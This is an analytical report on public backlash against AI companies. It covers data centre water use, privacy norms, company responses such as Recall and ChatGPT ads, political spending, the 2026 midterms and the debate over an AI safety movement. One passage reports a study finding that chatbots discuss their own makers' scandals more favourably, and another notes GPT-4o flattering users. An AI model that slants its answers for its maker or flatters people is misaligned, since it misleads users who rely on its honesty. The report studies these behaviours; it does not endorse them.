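Some of the most alarming figures were wrong. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population used. That figure was about a thousand times too high because she had misunderstood a unit. Hao thanked Andy Masley, the head of an effective altruism organisation, for pointing out the error (Molly Taft, Undark, 2025). Masley argues in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* that AI's water use is not a problem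 nationally, locally or personally.

He has a good case about personal use. Data centres use water mainly to cool their processors, and some of it evaporates in cooling towers. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) estimates that the median Gemini text prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water. At that rate, half a litre would be enough for about 1,900 prompts. Sam Altman gave a similar figure for an average ChatGPT query, a fifteenth of a teaspoon, but didn't define an average query or say whether he had included training.

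Other estimates are much higher. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a range of 0.3 to 34 millilitres per query across different models. The French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer (a few hundred words), including indirect use, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025). At that rate, a half-litre bottle would cover about 11 answers. But producing a single burger takes more than 400 gallons of water, so skipping one would save as much water as forgoing about 34,000 answers, even at Mistral's rate.

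Total water use is harder to estimate. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) says that American data centres, including those that do no AI work, directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. It also cites an estimate that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes a Harvard estimate that 472 large data centres account for about 300 billion litres (79 billion gallons) a year, three-quarters of it from electricity. The two sources roughly agree on direct use, at just under 20 billion gallons a year, but their figures for water used to generate electricity differ more than threefold.

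The difference comes partly from how many data centres each estimate covers, but methods vary too. Masanet found that researchers' choices in designing such studies could change an American estimate about 24-fold. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told Taft that he would leave out the water used to generate electricity, because people don't usually count it for other industries. Leaving it out makes comparisons fairer, although the power stations still use the water.

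Taft reports that each of America's 16,000 golf courses could use 100,000 to 2 million gallons of water a day. Even at the lower figure, watering every course daily would take about 580 billion gallons a year, roughly 30 times what data centres use directly. But data centres are growing quickly. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that unless data centres become more efficient, they could consume 60 to 110 billion gallons a year by 2030, or 4 to 7 percent of all the water consumed by customers of American public water systems.

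Masley's argument is weakest at the local level, because a national average doesn't show whether a town with a small reservoir has enough water. Data centres need the most water on the hottest days, according to Han and colleagues, and their peak daily use is often six times their average and sometimes more than ten times. A data centre that averages 500,000 gallons a day could need 3 million on a hot August day, when everyone else wants more water too. The town has to build enough pipes and treatment plants to meet that peak. Data centres also evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, compared with about 12 percent for other customers, so they return much less for others to use.

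In Newton County, Georgia, a request for 6 million gallons of water a day for a proposed data centre could have used up the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water," said a representative of the local water authority. A Virginia county recorded that expanding one project's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to its neighbours and impair their development. Money can solve some of these problems. A technology company promised up to $400 million for water infrastructure around its Louisiana data centres, and a developer in Wisconsin paid more than $100 million. But new supplies can take years to build, and some places have no obvious source of more water.

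The Chilean complaint is also still valid after Hao's correction. Google had still requested more water for the data centre than all the local residents used, in a country that had been in drought for nearly 15 years. It halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effect of climate change on the aquifer.

A case in Fayetteville, Georgia, is less clear. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026) reports that residents complained of low water pressure and later learned that a data centre campus had taken nearly 30 million gallons without initially paying. According to Tom's Hardware, the county charged the developer, QTS, $147,474 but did not fine it because, the county said, QTS was its "largest customer". Meanwhile, the county was asking residents to stop watering their lawns. But TechRadar (2026) reports that QTS said it had used the water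 for construction, not cooling. In The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy*, county officials blamed a confusingly worded letter for many misconceptions. The residents had good reason to feel that the county had treated them unfairly, but the case is poor evidence of how much water AI needs.

Secrecy makes exaggeration more likely. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought a newspaper for months to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used, calling the figure a trade secret. Trygve M. (2026), in *Analyst Notes*, an article for the data organisation USAFacts, says that the federal government still publishes little about data centres' water use. Residents who can't get a figure may reasonably suspect that it is high. Distrust of whoever manages a risk is also one of Sandman's causes of outrage.

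The Water Foundation reports that local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 data centre projects worth $41 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though water was only one of the campaigners' concerns. Such pressure does not always help the environment. A developer can avoid evaporating water by using dry cooling, but that takes more electricity. Han and colleagues cite a Louisiana project where evaporative cooling reduces electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling, at the time of year when the grid is most strained. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) notes that two data centres can do the same AI work with very different water use, depending on their cooling and power supply, and recommends regulating cooling and power supply instead of the AI work itself. In a wet region with an overloaded grid, a campaign against all water cooling could easily make things worse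 by increasing electricity demand.

Taft suspects that many people who are angry about AI's water use think AI isn't worth any water at all. They eat burgers without worrying about the water used to make them because they value burgers. If she is right, a more accurate figure for the water each query uses won't change their minds.

### Wrongs that injury counts miss

People can also be right to feel wronged when nobody can measure an injury. If a stranger reads someone's diary and puts it back, the owner may lose no money and never find out, but most people would still say the stranger did something wrong. Much of the anger at AI companies is about wrongs like this, such as using people's work without asking or putting a dead man's face into a joke. A comparison that counts only deaths and lost income will make that anger look irrational.

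When such complaints concern information, one way to judge them comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. Norms of appropriateness govern what people reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern who may pass it on to whom. In an example from Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. The doctor may then share the details of the condition with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

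On this view, making information public does not make every use of it acceptable. When people post holiday photographs on Instagram, they expect others to view and perhaps share the photographs. They do not expect a stranger to make new pictures of them with Meta's chatbot, so Muse Image broke the norms under which they had posted. Grok's edits broke those norms far more severely. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's critics on commercial data, since people who share their location with a weather app have not agreed to let the military use it to learn where they sleep.

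*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to chatbots that remember past conversations. A user might ask for advice about an illness and later ask for help with an email to a colleague. If the chatbot uses what it learned about the illness when it writes the email, it has moved medical information into a professional setting, even if no outsider sees the original conversation.

Consent doesn't fully solve the problem. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, point out that someone who lets a company train on their data can't meaningfully agree to everything a model might later produce from it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes a similar case for artists, who may accept one use of their work but find another repugnant, and so need to be able to limit how people use what a model makes from it. A singer might allow a model to learn from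 her recordings for a music lesson but not for a political advertisement. A simple opt-in, which most protesters would count as a victory, doesn't let her make that distinction.

Contextual integrity explains some of the cases better than others. It explains little about Sky if, as the evidence suggests, an actress was speaking in her own voice, because no information about Johansson was passed on. It also can't rank wrongs by seriousness. Norms can be unsettled or not worth defending. A company could appeal to a norm of confidentiality to hide how much water its data centre uses, and the public would be right to reject that appeal. Nissenbaum allows for this in passages from her later book, reproduced by Internet2, where she asks whether norms serve the values and purposes of the setting as well as whether people are used to them.

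Outrage can also be based on a mistake. Adobe's customers objected to something that would have been wrong, but by Adobe's account it had not happened. Sandman (1991), in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage*, warns that outraged people pay little attention to data about hazards, and the same is probably true of data about who did what. Anger is therefore better evidence of which norms people care about than of whether a company has broken them. Checking whether it has still requires someone to read the contract, test the product or measure the water.

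## How companies respond to backlash

A company usually has to respond to an outcry before anyone has established whether the critics are right. The AI companies in these cases have responded in seven main ways.

| Response | Example | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise and narrow the feature | OpenAI expressed regret to Bryan Cranston and strengthened Sora's guardrails | Five months, until OpenAI loosened its rules on photographs of real people |
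| Change a default | Microsoft made its Recall feature opt-in | Still opt-in at its release ten months later |
| Charge for access | X limited public image requests to Grok to subscribers | Five days, until X had to go further |
| Pause and bring it back | Google stopped Gemini from drawing people | Six months |
| Strike a deal with the critics | OpenAI agreed to license Disney's characters | Just over three months of a planned three years |
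| Wait | Google kept a NotebookLM voice that resembled David Greene's | No concession, and Greene sued after 16 months |
| Refuse | Stack Overflow kept its deal with OpenAI and restored the answers that protesters had overwritten | No concession, and the deal survives |

Charging for access was the least effective response because women objected to the pictures Grok made of them, and paying users could still make those pictures. A deal with critics should last longer because both sides agree to it, but it can still lose most of its value, as Disney's licence to OpenAI did when OpenAI closed Sora. Such deals are also available only to critics who own something the company wants.

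Because a pause is meant to be temporary, what the company changes during it is a better measure of its response than how long it lasts. Google used a newer model when it restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people, whereas a company that only waits for reporters to lose interest has conceded very little. Waiting out criticism and refusing to change both work best when the people objecting can't sue.

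### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes frequent snapshots of the screen so that people can later search for anything they have seen on it. Microsoft said the snapshots would stay on the device and that users could pause the feature or exclude particular apps. Many people were still horrified, because a snapshot can capture a bank balance or a private message.

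Microsoft said in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that it had heard "a clear signal" before any customer had the feature. Recall would be off by default. Users would have to prove they were present, for example with their face or fingerprint, before viewing their snapshots, and Microsoft would encrypt the search index. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, Microsoft decided to release Recall first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished software.

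Microsoft released Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs outside the European Economic Area on 25 April 2025, after what Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025) called "significant security changes". According to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), Recall was still opt-in and people could remove it completely.

Backlash very probably caused the delay, because Microsoft had meant Recall to be the main attraction of computers that were about to go on sale. Microsoft also had its own reason to listen, since it had declared security its top priority on 3 May and a leak of people's snapshots would have badly undermined that commitment. The critics pointed to flaws that Microsoft could fix without giving up the product, whereas no fix would satisfy an illustrator who objects to the whole idea of an image generator.

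Early in 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form. The opt-in rule may have contributed, since most people leave their settings alone, but so may two years of bad publicity. By October Microsoft was testing a separate app, Context Vault, that people must install themselves. It takes no automatic screenshots and searches only what they choose to add, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. Early reactions were still rather negative.

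### From app suggestions to advertisements

ChatGPT's users won a much shorter reprieve. In late 2025, ChatGPT began suggesting other companies' apps during conversations. Someone discussing buying a house might see a suggestion to open Zillow, a property website. Users posted screenshots and complained that ChatGPT now had advertisements.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied on 5 December that anything that feels like an ad needs care and that "we fell short". He said OpenAI had turned the suggestions off while it made them more precise, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was less apologetic, writing the next day that OpenAI was not testing ads and any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". He added that if OpenAI did pursue advertising, it would take a thoughtful approach.

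OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026, six weeks after Chen's post. Senator Markey's office described this in a letter as the first time a major AI company had planned to put ads in a chatbot. OpenAI began showing the ads on 9 February to adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a cheap subscription (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

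Turley had not promised to keep ads out, so OpenAI did not break its word. But it introduced real ads nine weeks after people objected to something that looked like one.

The protest may have influenced how OpenAI designed its ads. It labels them and separates them from ChatGPT's answers, which addresses the confusion people complained about in December. It also says that ads don't influence the answers and don't appear near topics such as health or politics. People on the free version can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day, and subscribers to Plus and more expensive plans see none. OpenAI might have chosen all this without the protest, since it had an obvious interest in keeping ads away from its best customers.

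### Does the anger fade?

In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ads. Outsiders can't check those metrics, but they can read what people write on Reddit. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzes 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. It uses AI models to identify which chatbot each post mentioned and whether the post was positive, negative or neutral about it, then compares equal periods before and after each new model's release.

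After OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. Complaints about lost features and forced upgrades declined sharply around the release of GPT-5.1, when people were calmer but not enthusiastic. By then, OpenAI had given GPT-4o back to subscribers and made its newer model warmer, so complaints might not have declined if it had simply waited.

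Companies could also misread these numbers. The worst reaction in the study was to R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Negative posts rose by 16 points after its release, but much of the anger came from people who wanted to use R1 and couldn't because demand had overwhelmed DeepSeek's servers. Negative posts fell by 10.5 points after Anthropic released Claude 4 alongside a popular programming tool.

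OpenAI may have learned a more cynical lesson from the long-term trend, which is that it can grow while a vocal part of its audience becomes unhappier. The share of Reddit posts about the company that were negative rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025, but ChatGPT kept growing, and OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026. Reddit's users are more technical than most people, and the software that sorted the posts made some mistakes, but the complaints evidently didn't stop OpenAI's growth.

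### Why releasing first can be rational

Suppose a company can release a feature today or spend three months consulting the people it might upset. The numbers here are invented. Releasing today would bring in an extra $40 million over those three months, but there is a 20 percent chance that backlash makes the company withdraw the feature almost immediately. Withdrawing it would cost the company that $40 million plus $25 million in repairs, cancelled subscriptions and damage to its reputation, for a total of $65 million. The example favors consultation by assuming it would remove the risk entirely.

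expected gain = early gains − (probability of retreat × cost of retreat)

expected gain = $40 million − (0.2 × $65 million) = $27 million

The company does better on average by releasing first. It would break even if the probability of a retreat were 40/65, or about 62 percent, so it should release the feature even if it thinks a humiliating retreat is slightly more likely than not.

Real early gains can be much larger. OpenAI's advertising reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That pace is about $83 million a month, though the first months must have brought in less.

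The company's calculation leaves out people who are neither owners nor customers. The next table adds harm to them, again with invented numbers. This harm is assumed to occur only in the 20 percent of cases where the release goes wrong.

| Harm to outsiders if the release goes wrong | Company's expected gain | Outsiders' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $27 million | $0 | $27 million |
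| $15 million, ending when the company withdraws the feature | $27 million | $3 million | $24 million |
| $200 million, because withdrawal can't undo it | $27 million | $40 million | −$13 million |

Backing down quickly is a reasonable safeguard when it ends the harm. Microsoft could fix Recall's planned defaults before anyone had used them, and a user who dislikes an app suggestion has lost a few seconds. But withdrawing an image tool does not delete the pictures people have already copied, and withdrawing a product cannot reverse a death. In the last row, the release does more harm than good, yet the company's expected gain is the same as before.

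The law can change that by making the company pay for the harm. If courts made the company cover half of the $200 million, its expected gain would fall to $7 million, and it would still release the feature. It would hold back only if it expected to pay for more than about two-thirds of the harm, which is less likely when victims can't afford a lawyer or can't prove what caused their injury.

Putting a price on such harm is crude, and averages can also mislead. A company that releases fifty features can absorb a few bad outcomes, but someone badly injured by one feature gets no share of the gains from the others.

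Besides the financial benefits, releasing early lets companies learn things from the public that they can't learn in a laboratory. OpenAI's tests, for example, had missed how badly GPT-4o flattered people. But a company can also learn a lot from a small release, as Microsoft did by giving Recall to volunteers who knew they were testing it. A small release gives up some of the early gains but exposes far fewer people to harm. It helps less when the people at risk aren't users themselves, like the women whom Grok's users undressed in images.

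The calculation also treats each release separately. King found that companies gave in more often when their reputation had already declined, so a retreat today may make the next one more likely. An executive who expects to leave before then, or who fears a competitor will release the same feature next week, may not give that possibility much weight.

### Good works and softer answers

A company can also try to improve its image without changing what people are angry about. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts of American companies announced between 1990 and 2005. After a boycott was announced, the targeted companies made significantly more of what the paper calls prosocial claims, which publicise good works such as donations to charity or efforts to protect the environment.

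Talking about something wholesome appeals to a company facing backlash because the company never has to mention the complaint. Denying an accusation means repeating it, and conceding means admitting that the critics had a point. In the 1980s, campaigners accused Heinz of selling tuna from boats that killed dolphins. Their leader did not expect to affect Heinz's revenue much, but he wanted people to think of a wholesome family brand as a slaughterer of dolphins. Talking about something wholesome is a natural defence against that kind of damage to a company's image.

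McDonnell and King found that boycotted companies increased their claims about good works more when the boycott got more media attention, when the company had a better reputation and when it already made many such claims. But companies with both a high reputation and a long record of publicising good works were less likely to react, apparently because they felt protected. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* reports that boycotts lead reputable companies to increase their philanthropy by up to 30 percent. However, the study measured what companies said about their good works, and a company can issue more press releases without giving away more money.

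OpenAI did something somewhat similar when it announced its advertising revenue. It presented the $1 billion as a milestone in "expanding access to AI". Advertising does help pay for the free version, so this isn't false, but it directs attention to wider access, which nobody objected to.

AI companies may also be able to soften criticism through their chatbots, which many people now ask about the news. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots are lenient towards the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 types of question. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how favourable its language and content were and whether it left things out.

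A simple comparison of scores would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder about everybody. Finke and Casper therefore estimated the contribution of each of these separately:

score = average + model + story + judge + question + θ × own company + error

"Own company" is ½ when a model discusses its maker and −½ when it discusses another company. θ (theta) measures how much more favourably a company's models discuss their maker than other companies, beyond what the other terms explain. A θ of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean the models were always entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies.

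| Company | Estimated favouritism (θ) | Clear evidence of favouritism? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | No |

In one answer, Claude discussed a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a billing problem, and advised the user to keep their subscription. That advice might be sensible, and the bias shows only across thousands of answers, so an ordinary user would have little chance of noticing it.

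These results show a tendency, but not that anyone intended it. A company could have trained its models to protect its reputation, or the models could have picked up the habit from training material in which employees speak well of their employer. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model might develop such a goal by itself. They point out that Anthropic, in its published principles, tells Claude to be cautious about causing the company legal or reputational harm, though that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, not from news stories.

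The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favouritism. This may be because companies are correcting the problem, or because newer models are better at recognising a test. The experiment didn't measure whether softer answers change what users think, so it can't show that those answers have weakened any backlash.

### Restraint and political money

Some companies avoid an outcry by not releasing the product, which leaves no public reversal to count. Recall is only a partial example, since Microsoft changed it before it shipped but after announcing it. In a closer example, Windows Central's sources said Microsoft had paused plans to add more buttons for Copilot, its AI assistant, to the apps that come with Windows. Those plans were known outside Microsoft only through the sources. Users had complained about the existing buttons, and in November 2025 thousands had attacked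 a plan to make Windows more reliant on AI agents.

Companies also limit releases for reasons other than fear of backlash. OpenAI restricted access to its voice-cloning tool in March 2024, citing the risk of misuse. Outsiders can't tell how much such a decision reflects ethical concerns, legal advice or a wish to avoid the backlash other companies have faced.

Companies and their investors can also spend money to change the political pressure they face. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports more regulation.

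Character.AI and X made their largest concessions after courts or regulators became involved. Electing friendlier legislators could make that involvement rarer, and the same amount of public anger would then affect companies less. Lobbying can do the same more quietly, by narrowing a bill before most voters have heard of it.

Independent political groups may be especially useful to an unpopular company. McDonnell et al. found that politicians may return a boycotted company's contributions, but a candidate can't return money that an independent group spends on its own advertisements. However, the spending can itself give people a reason to distrust the company, and an opponent can easily turn it into a campaign issue.

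### The mathematicians' objection

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous unsolved problems to show off their models. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that a solution matters mainly as a sign that people have understood something, and that treating solutions as a benchmark harms the subject. Mathematicians had already called for action on AI's effects on their research in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed.

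The companies have not visibly retreated. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, which concerns the limits of efficient calculation, had been open since the 1970s.

Twenty-five medallists, however distinguished, are too few to count as a widespread public reaction, and most ChatGPT users have probably never heard of the dispute. The companies also wouldn't miss the medallists as customers. The medallists could refuse to help with the research, but the companies employ their own mathematicians, and a famous proof impresses investors and recruits.

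It is also unclear what a concession would involve. Meta could switch off a feature, but a company cannot undo the solution to a mathematical problem, and one that stopped working on a problem would expect its rival to publish the proof instead. The companies could still give mathematicians more say over which problems to attempt, or put more work into explaining the proofs. Less than three months have passed since the medallists objected, and outsiders would not know if a company had left a problem alone because of the objection.

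## Can public legitimacy work as a safety lever?

Most of the concessions so far concerned things people could see or use, such as a voice or an image tool. Some people worry more about dangers that have not happened yet, such as AI escaping human control, and hope public disapproval can slow the research that might lead to them. They want to use legitimacy as a safety lever, a way for people inside or outside a company to make its AI development less dangerous.

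They reason that an AI company needs not only customers but also researchers, investors, electricity, planning permission and a government that lets it operate. All of these are harder to get if most people think its conduct is not "proper, or appropriate", in Suchman's words. A company that lost enough acceptance would have to slow down or redirect its most dangerous work.

For public legitimacy to work as a safety lever, people must disapprove of AI development and care enough to act. Their anger must reach someone who can make a company change course, such as a legislator or a major investor. The company must change the work that is actually dangerous, which may not be the work people complained about, and a less careful competitor must not take its place. There is good evidence that people disapprove, and some evidence that they can reach people with power. Getting a company to change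 the right thing is probably the weakest step, because outsiders see so little of what AI companies do.

### Dislike and rising use

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four percent thought it was too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent chose "about right" and 8 percent chose "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

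Pew had asked a similar question in February, with "not sure" as an extra option. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace", 2 percent "too slowly" and 16 percent "not sure". The extra option seems to have drawn people from the two calmer answers and hardly any from "too quickly". The wording therefore probably doesn't explain the worried majority, although the polls were seven months apart.

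Acceptance of AI also fell in Switzerland. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked 1,514 adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023 the same questions about seven situations in which AI might make or assist a decision. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys. The share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18 to 26 percent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. The study cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, and the second survey is more than three years old.

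Meanwhile, more people are using AI. Forty-nine percent of the 5,119 Americans in Pew's survey used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*. Among those aged 18 to 29, two-thirds used chatbots and nearly half expected AI to have negative effects on society. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November.

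People can use something and still disapprove of it, especially if their employer expects them to use it or their classmates already do. But rising use protects companies from lost revenue, the most direct consequence of disapproval. It also gives executives reason to think people will drop their objections.

In an August comment quoted by Willison (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He thought they would win people back by actually curing cancer, not by advertising. If he is right, a company could regain its legitimacy by being useful even if its research stayed just as dangerous. Public acceptance would then be a rather unreliable lever, since it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

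Many people who dislike AI care more about other issues. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, but notes that it did not appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll of the issues Americans consider most important.

### Data centres and the midterms

People can vote against data centres near them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters in American towns and counties decided 41 measures on data centres in November 2026, and all but one went against the industry. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational limits on large developers that seek tax breaks.

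Such measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so they do not show what the whole country thinks. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. More people named electricity costs than job losses as their biggest concern.

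Opposition to data centres may not make AI safer, because a developer could win over many opponents by paying for their electricity without changing its AI.

Still, AI companies need computing power, and local opposition may restrict it more than any boycott could. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Other analysts expected AI spending to stay strong in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Both forecasts could be right, because companies can build in friendlier states or abroad.

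A shortage of computing power caused by moratoria would also leave each company to decide what to cut. When OpenAI needed more computing power in March 2026, it closed Sora and reportedly gave Sora's share to a new model. Companies might again cut consumer products first and their most ambitious research last.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections, but analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more people said this about other issues, such as corruption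 and the cost of living. Voters could call several issues major, so the 56 percent does not contradict Gallup's finding. The question also combined AI with data centres, so some voters may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills.

Political groups that favour regulation did well, although they also had more money. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million from groups concerned with AI safety or opposed to the power of AI companies, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side. All 11 candidates opposed by two of the pro-regulation groups lost. Many of them might have lost anyway in such a one-sided election, but members of Congress may still not want to risk these groups' opposition.

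Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law early in 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it, and he has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes one of his earlier orders on AI as a challenge to the will of voters in both Democratic and Republican states. A president who disagrees with clear public opinion can use the veto to keep it from becoming law for years.

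### The case for public campaigning

PauseAI, the best-known AI protest group, wants an international pause on training the most powerful AI models until people know how to make them safe. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in March 2026.

Experts without voters behind them tend to lose to lobbyists with money, which is one reason to campaign in public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to the subject, discusses why so much good safety research never becomes regulation. It suggests that what is missing may be an organised public, which keeps a safeguard in place once the industry starts lobbying against it.

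*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that campaigners should meet people at town halls, in unions and at churches. People there may not share a researcher's fear of human extinction, but many already worry about a few companies gaining too much power, and a coalition could start from that concern. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* similarly recommends connecting AI to existing campaigns against the power of large technology companies and choosing issues rooted in people's daily lives.

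Some evidence supports this choice of message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI have increased public interest in regulating it, and argues that people react badly to hearing about existential risk. But a campaign that wins support by talking about jobs or deepfakes may get laws that address only those issues. Its organisers would still have to persuade supporters to care about other dangers.

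Campaigners also have a democratic argument. If AI researchers are right that their work might endanger everyone, then everyone, including people who can't follow the technical details, has a claim to be heard before the work continues.

Public opposition has already defeated one important proposal, a ban on state AI laws that 99 senators voted to remove from a federal bill in July 2025. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and a prominent critic of building a popular movement, says this happened because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

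### Leicht's objections

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht still argues against a popular movement, partly because a movement needs a fixed demand while good AI policy keeps changing. Campaigners who had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal limit based on computation used in training, would now be defending something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a movement can't easily tell its supporters why its demands have changed or whether it is winning.

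He also expects other causes to take over such a movement. People would join because they dislike big companies or fear for their jobs, and those concerns are easier to campaign on. Public alarm would again not match the harm, and this time the campaign itself would have created some of the misdirected alarm.

In a later essay, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once AI becomes a major political issue, policy will depend on the national mood more than on the merits of each proposal. Voters may blame AI for job losses that have another cause. He thinks careful rules on the most advanced models are better made before AI becomes a major issue, by experts and politicians who can compromise without much publicity.

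Campaigners can reply that AI has become a political issue whether or not they wanted it to. Democrats in more than 130 federal and state races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a count that Merchant quotes. If people will be angry anyway, it may be better for someone who understands the risks to help them decide what to ask for. Leicht partly agrees, since he recommends preparing good proposals for issues that will inevitably become prominent.

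Leicht's trust in quiet compromise is also questionable, because companies have little reason to compromise with experts who can't threaten them. He accepts that if the industry refuses all regulation, its opponents have a rational motive to stir up the public. He answers the democratic argument by saying that elected representatives should have a chance to work out a solution, which voters can judge at the next election. That is a reasonable account of representative government, but it assumes that a few years' delay is tolerable, which a campaigner who expects a catastrophe within those years won't accept.

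Events have partly supported his worry about partisanship. Around the end of May 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll that September, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. The gap could be wider only because the pollsters and questions were different, but an election campaign had also begun. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report that Democrats plan to use anxiety about AI in the next presidential race. If restraint on AI becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may oppose it for that reason, and a law that one party passes is easier for the other to repeal. For now, most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, and 39 percent of all adults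 trust neither party to handle it.

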